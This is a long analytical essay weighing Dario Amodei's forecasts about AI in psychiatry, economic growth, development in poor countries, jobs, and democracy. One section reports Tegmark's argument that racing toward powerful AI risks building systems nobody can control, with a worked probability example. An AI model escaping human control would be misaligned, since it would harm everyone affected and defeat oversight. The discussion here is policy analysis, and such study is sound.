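The record of brain science gives little reason to expect fast cures. *Rewriting the Grand Plan of Clinical Neuroscience* argues that it was clear by the 2010s that basic research in neuroscience and genetics had not produced new treatments that helped patients much more than existing ones. Brain scans had not provided reliable tests for mental illness either, because patterns differed between people and often did not recur in later studies.

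Part of the problem is that psychiatrists define most mental illnesses by their symptoms, because they don't know the causes. In the standard American manual, a diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or a loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common and may not have the same disease.

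This makes good drugs hard to recognise. Suppose depression is five diseases of equal frequency, and a drug works for only one of them. Its average effect across all patients is a fifth of its effect on those it helps, so a trial of all patients would need about 25 times as many people as a trial of only those it helps. AI could help by finding the groups in genetic data, brain recordings and medical histories. Researchers would then have to test whether the groups respond to different treatments.

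Patients with depression also often improve on a placebo. In a typical trial, about 50% of patients might improve substantially on the drug and 38% on the placebo. A trial needs about 260 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. If 80% improved on a much better drug, fewer than 20 people per group would be enough. Amodei's argument that very effective drugs need smaller trials therefore holds in psychiatry too, if such drugs exist and researchers give them to the right patients.

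Animal experiments are less helpful in psychiatry than in other fields of medicine. In one common test, researchers put a mouse in water and measure how long it struggles before it floats. Some antidepressants make mice struggle for longer, but mice can't report symptoms such as feeling hopeless or hearing voices. Choosing drugs with such a test may also favour those that resemble existing ones.

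Studying people directly is difficult because scientists can't slice up a living patient's brain as they did the mouse's. Ordinary scans track blood flow through blocks of tissue that each contain huge numbers of neurons, and electrodes inside the brain require surgery. AI might invent better sensors or get more information from existing scans, but researchers would still have to show that the new measurements were safe and clinically meaningful.

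Researchers can sometimes find a treatment before they understand the illness. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported treating mania with lithium. He had tried it after seeing it calm guinea pigs, which were probably calm because the lithium had made them ill. Doctors still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although nobody fully understands how it works. AI could suggest many more drugs to try, but researchers would still have to ask patients whether they felt better.

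## How much faster could economies grow, and would poor countries share in it?

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade (*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). Some AI researchers think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, which Davidson calls "explosive growth" (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021). At 30% a year, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at its usual 3%.

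Some forecasters have today's AI tools in mind, while others imagine machines that can do any job. They also disagree about how much the work that still needs people would hold back the rest of the economy. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this second disagreement explains most of the gap between their forecasts.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. A bakery raises its total factor productivity if it bakes more bread with the same staff and ovens.

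His method is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If a task makes up 10% of a firm's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 2%. He gives his numbers in a column, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Studies of simple writing tasks and customer service suggested that AI tools saved 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years:

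4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is the gain for the whole decade. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The calculation is reasonable for the AI it describes, but both numbers are based on tools "currently available" in 2024 or earlier. A chatbot that helps write a grant proposal is very different from an AI that can do the research. If AI affected 30% of tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year.

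Other economists got larger results without assuming much better AI. Cunningham (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year from OECD economists and 0.29 from the European Central Bank. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his method leaves out AI's effect on research. If researchers in more fields could make discoveries by using more computing power, that alone might double productivity growth.

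### When AI replaces workers and researchers

An economy can't normally double its workforce in a few years, because people take about two decades to grow up and train. Companies could add AI workers much faster. Suppose each additional AI worker costs $10,000 in chips and other equipment, and earns its owner $5,000 a year after expenses. If owners spend half of these earnings on more AI workers, the AI workforce grows by 25% a year, and faster still if chips get cheaper. It keeps growing until something else runs short, such as energy, land or people to do the jobs that AI can't.

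AI systems that do research would add a second source of acceleration by finding ways to make everything else more productive. Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who later built the model of research budgets) and Charles Jones study both effects in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, and find that growth could explode if machines took over both production and research completely. But they find that even nearly complete automation might produce only steady growth, because growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

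Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the first effect. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50 to 70%.

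In a version of the model less favourable to growth, displaced workers never found other work, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and AI developers captured only part of the value they created. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

Potlogea and Ho don't treat these results as forecasts. The default version of the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project planned to spend in total. They can't fully explain this gap. Investors may have been too cautious, but the model may also omit something that investors can see.

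Epoch AI notes that the model leaves out robots and lets software replace people in every task, including physical ones, which makes its predicted growth too fast. But the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes predicted growth too slow. If an AI invented a much better battery, the invention would add nothing to growth in this model.

### Why weak links slow growth

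An example shows how a few hard-to-automate tasks can hold back a whole economy. A clinic has five record-keepers and five carers. Every patient needs both, and each worker can handle ten patients a day, so the clinic treats 50. Then AI takes over the records at no cost. The five record-keepers retrain as carers, and the clinic treats 100 patients a day.

After that, better record-keeping AI makes no difference. The clinic grows only as fast as care improves, so if carers become 1% more productive each year, the clinic grows by 1% a year. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy. The clinic also now spends all its money on care, which used to account for half. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When one activity becomes very productive, it gets cheap, and activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy. Farming became far more productive in the 20th century,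 and its share of rich economies shrank.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some share of the economy, s:

Output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks can't make up for each other at all, as in the clinic. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and infinite productivity at a single task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The default setting in GATE works out at about 0.61. Putting both values into their formula gives very different results:

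| What machines do with infinite productivity | Output with σ = 0.3 | Output with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times as large | 1.03 times |
| Half of all paid work (a third of the economy) | 1.19 times | 1.87 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | About 100 times |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from a seemingly technical choice. *GATE* warns that economists have very limited data for choosing numbers of this kind. The formula also ignores what displaced workers go on to produce in other jobs, which was the whole gain in the clinic.

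Jones and Tonetti argue that automation has driven most past growth. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, US total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less by 2023. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. However, they measured which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half the tool's figure, their minimum estimate of that gap across the private business sector would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

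They then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income isn't meant literally, but it shows how strongly the result depends on whether the last few tasks still need people.

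Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a figure of 13% by 2040 for the fast case and calls it far too low. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in effect argues that the large gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Both could be right if robots become good and cheap soon, since many weak links are physical, including Jones and Tonetti's examples of running a kindergarten and rewiring an old building.

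### What economists expect, and what the data show

Most economists expect something much closer to the slow future. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists' typical forecast was US growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections of around 2%.

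The forecasters gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with a range of 1% to 7%. Their reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and wars. Some added that no developed country had ever sustained growth above 10%.

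An economy with such robots would have few weak links, so 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the scenario unless governments or customers refused to use the robots. But economists are right that previous inventions took decades to raise productivity, and GATE's prediction for 2027 shows that theoretical models can fail badly too.

The latest figures for American productivity growth are good but not extraordinary. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. These figures change as more data arrive. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people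 had worked fewer hours than it had estimated.

AI probably explains little of this improvement, which started before most people had heard of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has had small effects on productivity so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* gives other possible causes, such as heavy spending on data centres and fewer immigrants in low-productivity jobs.

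The effect is still small because AI is used in only a small share of working time. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but for less than 6% of all working hours. If AI raised output in those hours by a quarter, total output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 1.5%. Realtid also cites an estimate that AI has added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth so far. Even if that is the total to date, it is roughly 40% to 75% of what Acemoglu expected in ten years. The measures differ slightly, but his forecast already looks low.

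### Could poor countries grow by 20% a year?

Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In Amodei's dream scenario of 20% growth a year, half the growth would come from better economic decisions and half from new technology that spreads by itself. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5 to 10 years.

The arithmetic supports only the end of that range, and only if the population stays constant. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so more people must share the extra output.

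| Growth of the whole economy | Growth of population | Income per person after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | None | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year | 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year | 2.5% a year | $2,800 | $4,100 |

China's output per person was about $13,300 in 2024. Allowing for population growth, sub-Saharan Africa would need 12 years of 20% growth to reach that level. Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the present United States. To do so after ten years of 20% growth, a country would need a starting income of about $12,100 per person. Mexico meets that threshold, but India's income would rise only from about $2,700 to $16,700.

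No large country has grown this fast for a decade. Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century. Guyana has grown by well over 20% a year since it started producing oil, but it has fewer than a million people and one huge new source of income.

Growth on this scale also needs a vast amount of construction, so good planning alone would not be enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the United States starts with about $2.50 of buildings, machines and other capital for every dollar it produces in a year, and 5% of that capital wears out annually. At the same ratio, a country growing by 20% a year would have to invest over 60% of everything it produced. Sub-Saharan Africa invests a little over 20%. Foreign investors could pay for some of the difference, and AI might make power stations and roads much cheaper.

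The half of the growth that comes from better decisions is also uncertain. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" that could match or beat the planners behind East Asia's growth. Those planners relied on a few strong policies, such as supporting exports. Other governments have had decades to study these policies, but many could not or would not copy them, often because powerful people benefited from the existing system. Governments would also have to choose to take an AI's advice, as Amodei acknowledges.

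Even a quarter of the growth he dreams of, 5% a year, would raise average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa by more than 60% in a decade if the population stayed the same.

### How quickly do medicines and AI reach poor countries?

Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. As support, he points out that campaigns have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio.

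HIV treatment is a good test of that guess. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, but cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Foreign donors soon began paying for treatment on a large scale, and by the end of 2010 about half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who then qualified for the drugs were taking them. That was 14 years after the breakthrough and nine years after the price fell. Amodei's timeline is therefore possible for a cheap drug, if somebody pays for it.

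Donors are now giving less aid. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid agency USAID's programmes, then closed the agency in July. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that worldwide aid for health would fall by 21% that year, from $49.6 billion to $39.1 billion. More capable AI would help charities spend what remains more effectively, but it would not replace the lost funding.

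Some medicines have been cheap for decades and still don't reach everyone. Measles killed about 107,000 people in 2023, mostly unvaccinated young children, although a vaccine has existed since 1963. AI could help by forecasting outbreaks and planning deliveries, but better products could help more. Amodei gives the example of a malaria vaccine that would work after a single dose, whereas existing ones need about four.

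Amodei also suggests methods that don't require anyone to visit every family, such as releasing mosquitoes with a genetic change that spreads through the wild population. These methods need political consent. In August 2025 Burkina Faso stopped a project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes there as an early step towards this method. Individuals can refuse too. When leaders in northern Nigeria told people to boycott the polio vaccine in 2003, the disease spread from there to countries that had got rid of it. He calls refusal the "opt-out problem" and expects it to fade, since most people eventually adopt useful technology.

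Digital technology can spread without donors or campaigns. Amodei notes that mobile phones became common in sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. AI could spread the same way because most people would use it on a phone, but so far rich countries use it much more. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the global South. Anthropic's figures for Claude, published in September 2025, show larger differences. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, while Nigeria used it only a fifth as much as expected. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and most Africans do not use the internet.

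Where AI is available, it could help schools that have too few teachers. If an AI tutor raised scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, an average student who used it would score higher than about 60% of those who did not, instead of 50%. Students without electricity or a phone would miss out, so the tutor could raise average scores but also widen the gap between students.

Farming may matter even more, because it employs about half of the workers in sub-Saharan Africa. Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution. The first greatly raised harvests in the 20th century through new crop varieties and fertilisers, but it helped Africa much less than Asia, partly because African farmers grew different crops and had less irrigation and worse roads. AI could help breed better cassava or sorghum faster, but farmers would still need roads to sell what they grew.

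### Will factories still offer a way out of poverty?

Japan, South Korea and China grew rich by moving people from farms to factories that sold goods abroad. They could compete at first because their wages were low. Amodei mentions that automation could make this path harder for countries that have not yet industrialised, and he leaves the problem to economists and policymakers.

Suppose a garment worker costs $150 a month in a poor country and $3,000 in a rich one. A machine that does the same job for $1,000 a month would replace the worker in the rich country but not the one in the poor country. Once the machine costs less than $150 a month, low wages no longer attract the factory, and the owner may prefer to build it close to customers, in which case the poor country never gets those jobs.

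In his work on "premature deindustrialisation", the economist Dani Rodrik found that something similar started before modern AI. Later industrialisers tend to run out of new factory jobs at lower income levels than earlier ones did. At its peak, manufacturing employed close to half of workers in Britain, but a far smaller share in most countries that industrialised recently. Rodrik attributes the pattern partly to trade and partly to technology.

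Services look less promising as an alternative than they once did, because customer service is among the jobs that AI does best. The Philippines has well over a million people working in call centres and similar businesses. Poor countries may keep their low-wage advantage longer in physical work, such as construction, tourism and care, but companies can't easily export most of it.

Cheap AI could also help poor countries skip this stage. A small firm in Lagos could get legal, engineering and marketing advice that only large companies can afford now, and a country with few doctors gains more from an AI doctor than a country with many. These gains would come as better and cheaper services, but they might not create enough jobs for the millions of young Africans who start looking for work each year.

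### Who earns if labour is little needed?

Automation helped the clinic's workers because records became free, all the money went to carers, and their work became more valuable. But if robots could also care for patients, the owner of the robots would receive all the money.

Jones and Tonetti find the same split in their model. Workers eventually receive nearly all of the economy's income if people are always essential for a few tasks, while owners of capital receive all of it if machines can do everything. In an intermediate case, owners receive a little over a third, about the same as now. Predicting who will benefit from AI therefore requires knowing whether machines can take over the last few per cent of tasks.

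The Tribune reports that labour's share of American output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI has so far had small and mixed effects on jobs. Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu* describes a survey of American firms in which large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, especially in finance and skilled services, while smaller ones often expected to add a few.

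Young workers may be affected first. According to Realtid, a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta warns that companies that automate junior jobs also remove the training that produces senior staff. The researchers suggest taxing the gains from automation and subsidising firms that keep junior roles.

Amodei expects people to remain useful for some time through comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, people could keep doing some jobs even if AI did every job better, as long as AI was scarce and had more valuable uses.

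This argument shows that people would have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If AI can do a year of bookkeeping for $500, no employer will pay a person much more than $500 for it. Amodei raises the possibility that, when AI is that cheap, an economy of AI systems could give resources to people according to some judgement based on human values. He says every such idea has many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation.

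Economists prefer more familiar policies. In the survey, 71.8% supported government help with retraining, though they expected it to raise the share of adults working or looking for work by only one percentage point in the rapid scenario. They expected that scenario to reduce the share from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth, which retraining would do little to change.

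Among economists, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, compared with 47.9% of the public. The gap was much larger for a programme guaranteeing everyone a job, which 57.1% of the public supported but only 13.7% of economists. Nearly half of the economists opposed a tax on computing power.

Growth would make a basic income easier to afford. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $4.1 trillion, or 13% of today's output. That is about 7.5% of the $54.7 trillion in output that economists expect in 2050 under the rapid scenario, ignoring population growth. But the government would have to collect the money from the owners of AI, because taxes on wages would bring in less as people stopped working. A poor country with no AI companies could do this only if it found a way to tax foreign ones or richer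 countries agreed to share.

### Would people miss work itself?

Amodei thinks it is mostly a mistake to worry that even people with enough money might feel useless if AI did everything better. He enjoys swimming and video games although they produce nothing of economic value, and he believes meaning comes mainly from relationships. People could still spend years on very difficult projects for their own sake. Chess is still popular decades after computers overtook the best players, which supports his view.

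The usual reply is that many people want others to need them, and a hobby can't provide that. A nurse may not mind being slightly worse than a colleague but might mind a great deal if patients were better off without any nurses. Amodei's list of future challenges includes pursuing research projects and starting companies, which people do today partly because the results matter to someone else.

Studies of unemployment seem to support the critics. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its only large factory. People had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in clubs and politics. But they were very poor and lived in a society that looked down on people without jobs.

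Lottery winners are a better comparison for people who have money without needing to work. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that Swedish winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade afterwards. But most of them kept working, though they could afford to work less, and employers still wanted them.

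## Would AI strengthen or weaken democracy and peace?

Amodei doubts that AI will inherently favour democracy. He recalls that American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, and that many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. China did not liberalise, and the internet may have helped autocrats more than their opponents.

### The entente strategy

Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente strategy", has four steps:

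1. A coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It protects its supply of chips, builds larger AI systems quickly, and keeps advanced chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries.
2. The coalition uses its AI to gain clear military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
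4. More countries join, until even the coalition's strongest opponents would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In autocracies, AI that censors could not block might then give people reliable news and help dissidents organise.

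In June 2026 Amodei added conditions for members, who would have to reject AI-powered repression at home and coordinate their safety rules. He wrote that a lead matters so much because a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

The current lead is much shorter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that tighter controls could extend this to 12–24 months. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, since it would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. The Decoder notes that critics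 also point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

### Would the winner control what it had built?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) thinks the strategy would fail even if the democracies won, and in *The Hopium Wars* he calls it a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose this one if either builds AI that nobody can control. He expects companies to build human-level AI before anyone learns to control it, and thinks a race would make both sides less careful.

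Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the democracies' chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but also raises the chance that they then lose control of their AI from 10% to 40%. Their chance of winning and staying in control rises only from 45% to 48%. If the risk of losing control rose to 50% instead, racing would lower their chance of winning and staying in control to 40%. So Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about how hard AI is to control.

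Anthropic replies that a large American lead over China would make AI safer. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. This argument is reasonable, but a lead over China would not reduce competition among American companies. It would help safety only if those companies, or their government, chose to use the extra time for it.

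Tegmark would prefer countries to develop "tool AI", controllable systems that do specific jobs. He would let companies deploy human-level AI only after they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe. He thinks China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, as it has for drugs and aircraft, because its leaders don't want to lose control either. Amodei answers that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down, since nobody could enforce an agreement.

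### How would China respond?

The plan gives China's leaders good reasons to refuse it. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the strategy and describes how it might work. China would receive AI's benefits if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India, and in the South China Sea. AI would then break through Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would demand democratic reform. If China's leaders accepted, they would therefore be helping to end their own rule.

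The history of nuclear weapons is not encouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control and giving up its weapons once the system worked. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Atoms for Peace program spread useful technology, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

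A rival might also attack before the coalition's lead became decisive. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this as a commitment problem. Both countries would be better off if the leader promised never to use its new weapon and the rival did not attack, but the rival has no way to enforce the promise once the weapon exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that powerful AI could find and strike nuclear submarines, or disable the satellites that detect launches. If Chinese leaders thought American AI could soon do this, they would have a strong reason to attack first.

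Even defensive preparations could make this worse. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both become less safe. Amodei could reply that falling behind an autocracy is more dangerous. The American nuclear monopoly ended without a war, which supports him a little, but it is only one case.

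Others want institutions that include rivals. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group can't inspect AI projects outside its borders, and that countries are less likely to follow rules they didn't help write. He prefers something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which covers both friends and enemies. He admits that inspection is difficult. Countries spent years negotiating a system to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

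Narrower agreements are possible. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that in late 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The think tank IFP recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The United States could do this while keeping its lead, so it has options besides racing China or trusting it.

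### AI in the Iran war

Armies already use AI to choose targets faster. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. That is one target every 86 seconds on average. Ten officers sharing the approvals and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes per target.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that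 a human makes the final decision. That protects civilians only if the human has enough time and information to reject the system's output.

### Can AI help citizens agree?

Amodei also hopes AI could improve democracies, and his idea that it could help citizens find common ground has the best evidence. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions.

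Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the most popular drafts. Members then voted on these drafts and criticised the winner, and the AI wrote new versions that took account of their criticism.

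In a separate test, the researchers trained one person in each group to write a statement and offered a bonus if the others preferred it. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human writers were not professional mediators, so the result doesn't show that AI can replace one.

People's views also moved closer together. The researchers scored agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. Just reading one another's opinions did not have this effect. But views also converged when the human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the method may matter more than the AI.

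The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had about that much influence on the first statements. After the criticism, their influence rose to 36%.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the AI does not check facts, so a misinformed group could easily agree on an inaccurate statement.

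Later work has mostly discussed such tools without testing them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that few studies have measured how well they work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the relationships people form when they deliberate. Those relationships may never form if citizens send their opinions privately to a machine.

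North's (2025) deeper objection is that liberal democracy exists to let people with conflicting aims live together without violence, and doesn't require them to agree. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason. Even so, a statement changes nothing unless somebody with power acts on it. When Taiwan's government wrote rules for Uber in the mid-2010s, it used an online platform that maps areas of agreement, but it could have ignored the results.

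### Fairer courts and better public services

Amodei thinks AI could help judges apply vague legal standards more consistently, though he does not want it to replace them. In 2025 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the model GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges. The judges' decisions had depended more on sympathy for the defendant than on precedent, while GPT-4o's depended more on precedent. Following precedent is more consistent but not always more just, because a good judge sometimes has reason to show mercy.

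Consistency also doesn't settle what counts as fair. Imagine an AI that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In group A, 50 of every 100 defendants would reoffend, and in group B, 20 would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants the AI labels high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, those who would reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, those wrongly labelled high-risk | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

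The high-risk label is equally accurate for both groups, and the AI finds the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get the label if they are in group A. Unless the AI predicts perfectly, it can't remove every such difference while the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to make the political choice of which kind of fairness matters most.

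The advice also helps only if judges use it. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores. The economist Megan Stevenson found that the law only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Public services may offer easier gains. About one in five Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, do not claim it. AI could find these people and fill in the forms, but it would have to be reliable, and current chatbots often are not. NPR reported that in a test before the November 2026 midterm elections, 14% of the answers seven chatbots gave about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the testers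 said they got similar results on its website.

Better AI should make fewer such mistakes, but it won't stop a government from using automation against the people it is meant to serve. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly earnings evenly across the year. Someone who claimed benefits for six months and then found a job therefore appeared to have been earning money while on benefits. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people, although lawyers had advised officials early on that the method was unlawful. As one protection, Amodei suggests giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

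### Surveillance and persuasion

Surveillance has helped autocrats more clearly than any of these tools has yet helped democracies. Leaked documents describe how a data system in Xinjiang, in western China, flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Martin Beraja and other economists later found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and that the technology helped prevent new ones.

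Those systems still relied on large numbers of police. With more capable AI, a government could read messages, transcribe conversations and list its critics using far fewer people. Amodei warns that democracies could do this too. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record conversations in public places on a huge scale. Such recordings were of little use when nobody could listen to them all. He wants new laws against this kind of surveillance.

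The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political adverts typically do. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about ten points. But participants had agreed to take part and paid attention, which most voters would not do for a campaign's chatbot. These effects are also far from the "brainwashing" that Amodei fears from an AI that knows someone for years, though no short experiment can rule out such an effect.

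### When rulers need fewer people

In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin, and the German army's leaders declined to defend the elected government. The coup still failed within days because civil servants refused to cooperate and workers held a general strike. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would remove this protection.

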